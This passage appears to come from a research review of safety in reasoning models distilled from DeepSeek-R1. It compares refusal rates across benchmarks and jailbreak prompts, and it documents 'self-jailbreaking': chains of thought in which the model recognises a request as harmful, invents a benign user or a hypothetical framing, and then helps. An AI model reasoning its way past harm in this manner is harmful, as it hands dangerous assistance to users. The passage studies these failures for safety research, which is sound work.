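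Other evidence suggests that students can still tell many safe and unsafe requests apart. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested models on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, adding safety guidance to the chain of thought. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by over 40% for DeepSeek's students, but only about 10% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The larger students kept most of their compliance with safe prompts, so they could evidently still distinguish the two groups fairly well but had not been acting on the difference. Smaller students lost more compliance with safe prompts, which suggests that they distinguished the two groups less well.

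The bigger students therefore probably refuse less in large part because their threshold for refusing is higher. Being worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones probably matters more in small students and with some training recipes. A firmer answer would require testing both a student and its starting model on matched harmful and harmless requests, such as those in JailbreakBench.

### Whether smaller students lose more

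Smaller students are usually less safe. Jiang and colleagues tested R1 and all six DeepSeek students on StrongREJECT, first with one response to each of 310 requests and then with five responses to each of 60.

| Model | Safe responses, 310 requests | Safe responses, 60 requests | Requests with all five responses safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 19.2% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| 7B student | 36.4% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
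| 8B student | 46.6% | 47.7% | 18.3% |
| 14B student | 42.8% | 58.0% | 26.7% |
| 32B student | 50.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% |
| 70B student | 55.3% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| R1 | 84.7% | 93.7% | 78.3% |

The last column shows how inconsistent the students are. The 70B student's responses were safe 60.0% of the time, but only a third of the requests got five safe responses out of five. A test with one response per request can't detect this inconsistency.

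*SafeRBench* (2025), which combines ten measures of safety, also rated the 7B student slightly safer than the 1.5B one, at 38.48 against 33.75. But *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found the reverse on plain requests, with harmful-compliance rates of 51.4% for the 7B student and 27.1% for the 1.5B one. The results may differ because the judges treated failed attempts to help differently, and such failures are common in very small models.

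These scores don't show how much the students' refusal rates fell, because there are no scores for the starting models. The best evidence on that is the OpenThinker pair that Zhao and colleagues tested, since both models started with refusal rates of about 95%. The 7B student's rate fell by 58 points and the 32B student's by 49. That difference is only slightly larger than the sampling error, and it comes from a single pair of models.

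Other comparisons don't show smaller models losing more. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the 1.5B student recognised risky content slightly better than its chat counterpart, and the largest fall was at 14B. The small mathematics chat model was weak to begin with, so its student had little to lose. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) fine-tuned a 3B and a 7B model on reasoning data, and its figures imply that about 20% of the 3B model's answers to harmful requests were harmful and about 25% of the 7B model's. The larger model had taken up thinking more readily, using it in 60% of its answers against 46%, and in both models about 40% of the answers with thinking were harmful. Without thinking, the rates were 1.9% and 4.2%. (The models chose when to think, so the requests in the two groups may differ.)

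A small student is likely to be less safe than a large one from the same family, but it is still unclear whether distillation reduces refusals more in small students than in large ones.

### Newer students

Students released since the first DeepSeek ones vary more widely, and some refuse much less. *Olmo 3* compares several reasoning models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on HarmBench, where a higher score means the model refused more of the harmful requests.

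| Model | HarmBench refusal score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 50.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 26.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 20.0 |

OpenThinker3-7B is newer than DeepSeek's 7B student and reasons better, but it scores 24 points lower on safety here. *OpenThoughts* found a 25-point difference between the two on HarmBench, although both models' safety scores were about 18 points higher there. The agreement on the difference is reassuring, given how much the scores themselves vary between studies. *OpenThoughts* attributes OpenThinker3's poor result partly to the lack of safety data in its training.

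A safety gap between reasoning and chat models can remain despite the better scores at the top of the table. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the chat and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B, which share a pretrained model. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.9% for the final chat version and 7.6% for the final reasoning version. On a second test, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 9.8% and 15.3%, respectively. The reasoning version was therefore far safer than the pretrained model but somewhat less safe than the chat version. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to reasoning.

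VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, shows a small loss of the same kind. On 200 requests with eight responses each, 16.6% of its final answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% for the Qwen model. Its developers used a broad mix of training methods, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the effect of distillation. In a larger audit by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B often failed to finish, giving a final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%. Two 1.5B reasoning models in the same audit did far worse, with unsafe rates of 54–58%, so very small reasoning models still have this weakness.

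Users can switch thinking on and off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights, so comparing the two modes tests the effect of thinking rather than distillation. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes and found more unsafe answers with thinking on at every size.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
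| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase at 8B was too small to be statistically clear. Results from larger Qwen models suggest that developers can remove the penalty altogether. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that switching on thinking in the original 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its harmful-compliance score on StrongREJECT prompts from 12.5% to 30.0%. Qwen released the July 2025 version as separate thinking and chat models, which scored 9.2% and 10.0% respectively. These models are far larger than the students, and the test had only 120 plain requests, but the results show that a model can reason at length without complying more often than its chat counterpart.

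## How the students reason about harmful requests

Students write their reasoning out, so researchers can look for the point where a refusal fails. The chains of thought show three different failures:

- missing the harm, where the student treats a harmful request like any other problem
- excusing the harm, where it recognises that the request is harmful and talks itself into helping
- reasoning harmfully before a safe answer, where the chain contains dangerous material but the answer refuses.

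A student model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, possibly because it has lost its knowledge of what is harmful. However, most of the evidence suggests that students recognise the harm but excuse it and help anyway, which means they still have this knowledge but don't act on it.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach made the most detailed study of the excuses models give for helping with requests they have recognised as harmful. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students and three sizes of s1.1. GPT-5 scored each final answer for harmfulness. Separately, it marked any sentence in the chain of thought that made such an excuse. The reasoning models complied with 60–95% of the requests, while the comparison models complied with fewer than 5%.

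Those high rates partly reflect the strict cut-off of 2 out of 5, a score the grading instructions give to mostly unhelpful answers with one non-trivial detail or some vague guidance. Some of the answers would therefore have been of little use. The increase is still real, because the same cut-off applied to both groups.

Depending on the model, 20–60% of the harmful answers followed a reasoning chain with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. Self-jailbreaking doesn't explain the other 40–80%, and Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms may contribute. GPT-5, the judge, made too few mistakes on the hand-labelled chains for its errors to account for the rest.

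They also sorted 100 self-jailbreaking chains from five models by hand and found six patterns.

| Pattern | What the model supposes |
|---|---|
| Benign intent | The user has a legitimate reason, such as testing security |
| Hypothetical situation | The question is only hypothetical |
| Positive rationalisation | Helping could have some good result |
| Legal speculation | An exception might make the act legal |
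| Educational purposes | The user is studying the subject |
| Fictional scenario | The request is for a story |

The patterns in the first three rows were among the most common, and one chain can contain several patterns. For example, when asked for help with extremist propaganda, s1.1-7B wrote that promoting hate is illegal in many places. It then suggested that the user might just be curious or writing a story, and later that the user might be a student researching extremism, before giving a step-by-step guide.

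The model probably didn't copy these excuses from its training traces. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's thousand or so traces for typical wording, such as "maybe the user", "hypothetical" and "fiction", and found none. Reasoning training may teach a general habit of considering several readings of a problem, which the student then applies to the user's motives. Self-jailbreaking also occurred in a 14B model trained to reason by reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it isn't specific to distillation.

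A model can make an excuse for complying with a harmful request and still refuse it. After the researchers retrained s1.1-7B with a few safety traces added, about 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking, with the same kinds of excuse as before.

### Whether students notice the harm

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the judge's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as rationalisation by a model that clearly understands the harm.

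Yong and Bach added a question to each StrongREJECT request, asking the model whether the request was safe or unsafe. The reasoning models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time.

This rules out the simplest form of overwriting, in which training on mathematics and code erases a model's knowledge of which requests are harmful. But training could still have overwritten the link between recognising harm and refusing. All 313 requests in the test were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The added question also directs the model's attention to safety, so the result doesn't show how often a student would consider safety unprompted.

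Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, measured how often reasoning models recognise harm without being prompted to look for it. They gave the models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, used Llama Guard to find the harmful answers, and used a large Qwen chat model to check whether the reasoning model had identified a risk in its chain of thought. In R1, 93.7% of the harmful answers came after the model had recognised the harm. The same was true of most harmful answers in the other models they tested.

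They call all such cases "self-jailbreak", which is broader than this report's usage because WildJailbreak prompts often contain a trick. They split these cases into three types.

| Share of cases with recognised harm | R1 | DeepSeek's 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreted the request as benign | 40.9% | 39.2% |
| Added a warning and answered anyway | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Got lost in the prompt's contradictory logic | 2.1% | 2.3% |

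In the most common failure, the model identified the risk, concluded that a disclaimer was enough, and helped without making any excuse for the user.

Chains that simply planned to include a disclaimer may explain much of what Yong and Bach left unexplained, because their judge looked for rationalisation and may not have flagged them. Multiplying R1's figures gives a benign reinterpretation in about 38% of all its harmful answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20–60%, and only a warning in about 53%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, different judges and mostly different models.

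The evidence that the students fail to notice harm is thinner. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), which presents safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's models, says the originals "often fail to detect the risk". In one of its examples, a user asks the 32B model about ways of executing a person, and the model lists historical methods. The question could easily be about capital punishment, so this is a poor test of whether the model notices harm. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. When a user asked DeepSeek's 1.5B student to recommend a weapon for seriously hurting someone, the quoted reasoning went straight to comparing weapons. The smallest students may miss harm more often than the larger ones, but a few examples can't establish that.

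*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* describes three ways R1 failed under jailbreak prompts. In some outputs, R1 raised a safety concern and then carried on with the task. In others, it raised a concern but was then misled by the prompt's disguise. In still others, it raised no concern. The study doesn't count how often each happened.

### Harmful reasoning before a safe answer

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports separate scores for reasoning and answers on AIR-Bench and three other tests, for both the teacher and the 70B student.

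| Share rated safe | 70B student, reasoning | 70B student, answers | R1, reasoning | R1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 40.4% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 20.2% | 22.3% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Code-interpreter abuse | 35.0% | 43.2% | 38.9% | 49.6% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 15.3% | 28.7% | 18.9% | 33.2% |

The reasoning was less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons. The teacher and the student had gaps of similar size, so distillation doesn't seem to have created them. They also understate how often harmful reasoning came before a safe answer, because any cases of safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer reduce the gaps.

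Jiang and colleagues pooled responses from R1 and all six of DeepSeek's students, had Llama Guard rate each reasoning chain and each answer, and counted the combinations of ratings.

| Reasoning | Answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT's plain requests, only 4% of the safe reasoning chains ended in an unsafe answer, compared with 61% of the unsafe chains. The other 39% of unsafe chains ended in a safe answer. These cases made up more than a third of all safe answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss a lot of harmful text in the reasoning.

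On WildJailbreak, only 18% of the unsafe reasoning chains ended in a safe answer. Models seem to give a safe answer after harmful reasoning less often when the prompt disguises the request, though the two test sets also differ in other ways.

*Chain of Risk* extends the comparison to 15 reasoning models and 41,000 prompts per model. Li and colleagues had two judge models score the reasoning and the answers from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. The reasoning was more harmful on average than the answers in all 15 models, but the largest average difference was only 0.028 points, partly because most responses scored low on most principles. The largest gaps were in models such as Gemini-Pro-3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, not in DeepSeek's students, but the 1.5B and 7B students were among the three models with the most severe failures overall. These students stand out more for how often they produce harmful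 text at all than for a mismatch between reasoning and answer.

### Shorter, longer and omitted thinking

If students usually recognise harm and then reason their way past it, less reasoning should make them safer. Jiang and colleagues tested this without retraining the students, by changing how much they reasoned. They removed the reasoning by inserting an empty thinking section, so that the student had to begin its answer at once. They shortened it by inserting a brief fixed thought that the model could answer without thinking much. They extended it by replacing the marker that ends the thinking section, sometimes with "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the chain had reached 10,000 tokens.

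| Safe responses on StrongREJECT | Normal thinking | No thinking | Brief fixed thought | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B student | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B student | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B student | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B student | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B student | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

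Even the 1.5B student gave safe responses 95% of the time when it answered without thinking. Answering without thinking also raised the students' scores on WildJailbreak, from 49–67% to 89–99%.

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because the judge normally read the chain together with the answer, and removing the chain also removed text it could flag. But when Jiang and colleagues rated answers alone, only 63.5% of the StrongREJECT answers were safe, even with R1 included in the pool. Ignoring the chain therefore can't fully explain the students' scores of nearly 100%, so omitting the thinking must also have changed the answers.

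The quality of those answers is less clear. The test used only harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether students answering without thinking also refuse harmless ones, and Llama Guard could rate a useless answer as safe. Still, the results suggest that students do have working refusals. Five of the six began as pretrained models, so their refusals must have come from pretraining or from DeepSeek's training data.

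Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, later found the same contrast on WildJailbreak for the 7B, 8B and 14B students. They conclude that safety degrades only when thinking is on. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they would need to compare the students with the starting models to show that safety doesn't degrade when thinking is off.

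Yong and Bach's explanation is that a model can't jailbreak itself if it doesn't think. This fits the results without thinking, but it doesn't explain why extended thinking also helped, by 6 to 32 points on StrongREJECT and 2 to 12 points on WildJailbreak, even though a longer chain gives the judge more text to flag. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gives a student more chances to reflect on what it has written and change course. However, Ri and colleagues found that forcing models to think beyond their natural stopping point made no difference to refusals in the four other reasoning models they studied.

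Less thinking isn't safer in every model. *SafeRBench* compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking increased the risk in the 0.6B and 235B models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. In Latif and colleagues' figures, thinking made Qwen3 slightly less safe at every size up to 8B, so the two studies may disagree about the mid-sized models. The effects in Qwen3 are far smaller than the 44 to 76 points that DeepSeek's students gained on StrongREJECT without thinking.

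### How one sentence can settle the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how much the chain matters. Their experiment used five chains per prompt and five answers per chain, and they compared the standard deviation of all the StrongREJECT scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a chain.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|
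| DeepSeek's 8B student | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the chain of thought constant removed about half of the variation in the two students and over 90% in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with explicit safety training.

These percentages probably exaggerate the chain's influence. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers are refusals and one complies fully. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Four of the five chains have no variation and the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average within chains is 0.08. That is 59% lower than the overall figure, even though the single compliant answer could have been chance. But chance can't explain the results on the more striking prompts. On one request about identity theft, all the answers from two of the 8B student's chains complied fully,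 and all those from the other three refused.

A student's answers to the same prompt could differ noticeably even when the whole reasoning chain was fixed. Some of this variation reflects how specific or convincing each answer was, but it suggests that a student's answer follows less strictly from its reasoning than GPT-OSS-20B's does.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain the outcome is decided, using 32 prompts per model for which the outcome clearly depended on the chain. They cut each chain after successive sentences and let the model finish it ten times from each cut. The variation in outcomes dropped sharply near the start of the chain in the 8B student, often after one sentence, but declined gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B.

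They then tested the 8B student's opening sentences directly, with 15 runs for each. Two openings for the identity-theft request had nearly identical wording. In one, the model noted that someone was asking it how to commit the crime, and all 15 runs ended in refusal. In the other, the model tried to work out how someone might commit it, and the average score was 0.98.

The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek's 7B student, which comes from a different model family (Qwen rather than Llama) but has the same teacher. Its average scores for those two openings were 0.13 and 1.00. The agreement holds across all 28 openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues list, which cover six prompts:

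- For 12 openings, the 8B student averaged 0.11 or less, and the 7B student averaged 0.33 or less on every one.
- For 11 openings, the 8B student averaged 0.60 or more, and the 7B student averaged at least 0.88 on every one.
- For the other five, both students gave mixed results.

All 12 openings that led to refusal mention a request, a query or the person asking, while the 11 that led to compliance present the matter as a problem for the model to work on. The study doesn't test this pattern, and six prompts are few, but it would make sense in models trained mostly on mathematics, where solving a problem doesn't require considering who set it. The pattern might also help explain why most responses with the brief fixed thought in the thinking-length test were safe. That thought said the model could answer, but it also mentioned the user.

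Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1. This is plausible, but it remains untested because they didn't try the openings on R1 itself or on a model with a different teacher. Many language models that weren't distilled from R1 might continue such sentences in the same way.

### Whether the students deliberate

Based on the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest more broadly that students might pick up "the form of deliberation without its full function", writing sentences that look like weighing a decision but contribute little to it. This might happen because a student learns to imitate traces, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning discovers strategies that earn a reward.

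Several of the results above fit this description. The outcome often depends on how the first sentence happens to frame the request, and the 8B student can write many more sentences of apparent reasoning without changing that outcome. Students also describe a request as illegal and then help with it. The description shouldn't be overstated, though, because Yong and Bach's activation measurements suggest that excuses in the chain of thought do push a model towards compliance.

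The evidence that distillation is the cause is much weaker. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the 8B student, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought, while DeepSeek documents no safety training for its students. Either difference could explain why GPT-OSS-20B's decisions form more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that the difference in size prevents a clean comparison of training methods.

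Ri and colleagues also found shallow deliberation in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They cut chains of thought off after the first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, so the outcome was rarely still open after the first fifth of the thinking.

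Some chains appear to switch from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the other way round. About 74% of these switches came too late to matter, when at least 95% of the sampled answers already fell on one side.

The two studies' findings about GPT-OSS-20B can both be right. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced its decisions only on prompts where different reasoning chains led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of them probably easy for the model. GPT-OSS-20B may deliberate on the hard cases and decide the rest almost immediately.

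Thinking also did not make any of these four models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, and the other three tended to comply more with both. Shallow deliberation about refusals is therefore probably common among reasoning models, including some with extensive safety training. Distillation may make it worse, but showing that would require comparing a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model and safety data.

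## Were refusals ever in the training traces?

The simplest explanation for the students' behaviour is that they never had a refusal to imitate. It rests on two premises:

1. A student learns how to handle harmful requests only from what its traces show.
2. Its traces show almost no refusals, or safe answers of any other kind, to harmful requests.

If a student model learns only from its training traces, and those traces contain no refusals, it doesn't learn to refuse. The open trace sets very likely contain no refusals, and DeepSeek's may contain almost none, although its general examples make this uncertain. But the claim that students learn only from the traces is too strong, because they also bring habits from earlier training. And even if both premises were true, they wouldn't explain why a model that already refused would stop.

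### What DeepSeek's examples contain

*DeepSeek-R1* divides the students' 804,745 training examples into five kinds and gives the number of examples and average length for each. Multiplying these two figures shows how much text each kind contributed.

| Kind | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 55.9% |
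| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 5.9% |

Mathematics and code make up about 75% of the examples but 92% of the tokens. General text makes up 22% of the examples but 6% of the tokens, because a typical code example is more than five times as long as a general one.

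The first four kinds can contain almost no refusals, because a trace that declined to solve its problem would have failed DeepSeek's correctness filter. Any safety traces are therefore almost certainly among the 177,812 general examples. DeepSeek says that these cover creative writing, open-ended questions, role-play, translation and questions about the model itself. It doesn't mention safety, but it presents the list as examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that there were no safety traces.

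Outsiders can't search the training traces to find out whether they included refusals. In the preprint, DeepSeek promises to release the data but gives "xxx" in place of the web address. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), mentions only a "data sample". DeepSeek generally discloses little about its data. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, scored the company zero on naming the main public datasets behind its models.

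### How much a few refusals would weigh

If the general examples include some refusals, how much a model could learn from them depends partly on how the training software weights examples of different lengths.

DeepSeek trained the students on 64 examples at a time. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss summed over all the tokens of example $i$, and $T_i$ the number of tokens. The software can average over tokens or over examples:

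$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{T_i}$$

Averaging over tokens gives general text about 6% of the total weight, and averaging over examples gives it 22%. In an average batch of about 343,000 tokens, a 100-token refusal would get 0.03% of the batch's weight under the first method and 1.6% under the second, more than 50 times as much. DeepSeek doesn't state which method it used, but averaging over tokens is common, so 6% is probably the better guess.

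Even a small share of refusals could have mattered, since s1.1 learned a new way of responding from about a thousand traces. If 2% of the general examples were 100-token refusals (an invented figure), they would make up less than 0.01% of the training text, but there would be about 3,600 of them.

The data also contains few examples that directly conflict with a refusal. Half a million solved equations don't show the student how to respond when someone asks for a weapon, so a small number of consistent examples could determine its response. A model that rarely refuses also assigns refusals a low probability, which makes their loss per token high.

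The token shares show where DeepSeek put its effort, but they are weak evidence of what the students could have learned. The students' behaviour is better evidence. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, even the 70B student responded safely all five times to only a third of the requests. Training on several thousand clear, reasoned refusals would probably have made it more consistent.

### The traces came before the safety training

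The order in which DeepSeek trained R1 also matters, because the students' data came from the middle of the process.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of reasoning traces in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran a first stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and chains of thought that stayed in one language.
3. It sampled reasoning traces from the resulting checkpoint, added the general examples, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set of about 800,000.
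4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, which included the safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. The result was R1.

The students learned from the set assembled in step 3. DeepSeek describes no safety training of the checkpoint before it wrote the reasoning traces in that set. Any tendency the checkpoint had to refuse probably came from pretraining. It could have picked up refusals there because DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in V3-Base's web text.

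Elsewhere, *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1 generated the 800,000 samples. This can't be literally true, because R1 was itself trained on them. DeepSeek could have made a second set with the finished model, but its description of the students' training refers back to the set from step 3. "R1" in that passage is probably shorthand for the whole project.

One result suggests that many of R1's refusals came from step 4. On a Chinese test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes this mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after the safety training, and estimates that it would have scored over 70% otherwise. If so, safety training lowered R1's score by more than 6 points by introducing refusals that the earlier checkpoint didn't make.

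The safety training was short. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. If each step still used 32 prompts, as in the first stage, those 400 steps could have included at most 12,800 prompts of all kinds, including mathematics. DeepSeek had 12,000 prompts for harmlessness alone, so it probably used only some of them. Still, the students could have benefited from this stage because the safety reward scored the chain of thought as well as the answer, whereas the helpfulness reward scored only the answer.

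R1 and its students therefore had the same supervised training data, but only R1 went on to step 4. R1 was also far safer than any of the students in Jiang and colleagues' StrongREJECT tests. This would make sense if the models learned little about safety from the 800,000 examples and R1 learned more in step 4, but R1's far larger size could also explain the difference.

However, the order of the stages may matter less than it first appears, because the choice of prompts had already ruled out refusals in the reasoning traces. The checkpoint generated these traces for problems with checkable answers, which a fully safety-trained R1 would also have solved. Using the finished model would have changed the students' refusals only if DeepSeek had also given it harmful requests.

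### The teacher's own safety record

The finished R1 wouldn't have been an ideal source of safety traces anyway. DeepSeek compared it with V3 on 1,120 questions, written in Chinese and translated into English, covering 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and outright refusals. DeepSeek then combined the questions with adversarial instructions and tested both models again. The figures below are for the models without DeepSeek's external filter.

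| | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: unsafe | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Plain questions: refused outright | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Plain questions: safe answer | 74.3% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial prompts: unsafe | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Adversarial prompts: refused outright | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial prompts: safe answer | 54.7% | 12.2% |

R1 and V3 were both trained from V3-Base, so this compares two ways of training the same pretrained model. R1 did worse despite its safety training. The difference on plain questions is well outside sampling error and concentrated in two areas. On questions about illegal activity, R1 gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time and V3 17.3%. On questions about harming people, the rates were 32.5% and 17.5%. R1 was slightly safer on questions about discrimination.

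DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. That may be fair with the filter on, which cuts the unsafe rate to 6.6%. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate of the six models compared.

The two models were closer on other tests of plain questions. Across six public safety tests, V3 averaged 91.5% and R1 averaged 85.9%. R1's average rose to 89.7% when the judge saw its answers without its chains of thought. When DeepSeek translated its own questions into 50 languages, V3 scored 75.3% for safety and R1 scored 74.2%. R1 is much weaker against adversarial prompts, where its unsafe rate was more than double V3's.

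The low refusal rates may reflect DeepSeek's preference for answers that point out the risk and give appropriate cautions. Its multilingual test gives an outright refusal only 4 points out of 5. About 69% of R1's responses to the plain questions were cautious answers of the kind DeepSeek prefers, so even if DeepSeek had asked R1 for safety traces, many would probably have been careful answers rather than refusals. Such answers can be good training examples, but they are harder to imitate well. A student that learns the warning without the judgement behind it will add a disclaimer and help anyway, which was the most common failure that Mao and colleagues found in both R1 and the 70B student. It is a guess that the students learned to do this from R1's careful answers, because their published training data doesn't show how many they saw.

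People who use DeepSeek's own service see many more refusals than R1 itself produces. The service checks each user message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, the conversation goes to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the response. With this filter, the share of plain questions refused rises from 5.6% to 27.3%, and the share of adversarial prompts refused rises from 1.9% to 87.3%. The extra refusals happen outside R1, so traces sampled from the model can't include them. Someone who knows R1 only through the service could therefore overestimate how many refusals there were to distil.

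### Refusals that may have come from DeepSeek-V3

The second premise is most doubtful for the general examples, which came largely from V3. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data, and for some tasks it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer. V3 is a chat model that gives mostly safe answers, so its fine-tuning data could well include refusals, and DeepSeek may have reused some of them.

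The students avoid helping with many harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that the 8B student answered 33% of the JailbreakBench requests harmfully and the 7B student 45%. Some of the other responses may have been useless rather than refusals. Both students began as pretrained models, so they may have already learned to refuse. If they hadn't, they must have learned it from the general examples.

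But the students may already have learned to refuse before distillation. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, three other pretrained models refused 48% of JailbreakBench requests on average. The models and judges differ, so this average isn't directly comparable to the students' refusal rate when they think, but the two are close enough that hidden refusals in the training data aren't needed to explain the students' behavior.

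With an empty thinking section, five of the six students gave safe responses to nearly every StrongREJECT request. That is far more than one would expect from refusals picked up in pretraining, even allowing for some useless answers that the judge rated safe.

One possible reason is that DeepSeek may have left the chain of thought out of V3's stock refusals, as it did with responses to simple queries such as "hello". The students would then have seen harmful requests followed directly by refusals, and few or no examples of reasoning that ends in one. They would have learned to refuse without thinking, but not how to reason their way to a refusal. This would fit both sets of results. The second premise would then be false as stated, since the data contained refusals. But a narrower version would be true, because the data would have contained hardly any safety traces, which include reasoning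 about the request.

DeepSeek could check this quickly by counting the refusals in its training data, with and without a chain of thought. Outsiders could test it more slowly by fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B on reasoning traces alone and seeing whether it also refuses nearly everything when it answers without a chain of thought. If it does, the refusals came from pretraining.

There are also informal user reports that DeepSeek's students deflect some questions about Chinese politics. This behaviour would be especially informative in the two students built on Llama, because it would probably have come from V3's fine-tuning data rather than from Meta. A Llama student that deflects these questions has probably seen some refusals in its training examples, though not necessarily refusals of requests about violence or fraud.

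### What the general chains of thought may have taught instead

The general examples may also have encouraged compliance. DeepSeek asked for chains of thought that begin with who the user is, what situation they are in and what they "truly need", including needs they haven't stated. This works well for ordinary questions, but with a harmful request it can lead the student to invent a sympathetic user with a legitimate purpose, which is the "benign intent" excuse that Yong and Bach often found in self-jailbreaking.

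It can't be the only source of such excuses, because the s1.1 models make them too, though their traces contain no typical examples. That also counts against the first premise, since a student is responding to harmful requests in a way that never appears in its traces.

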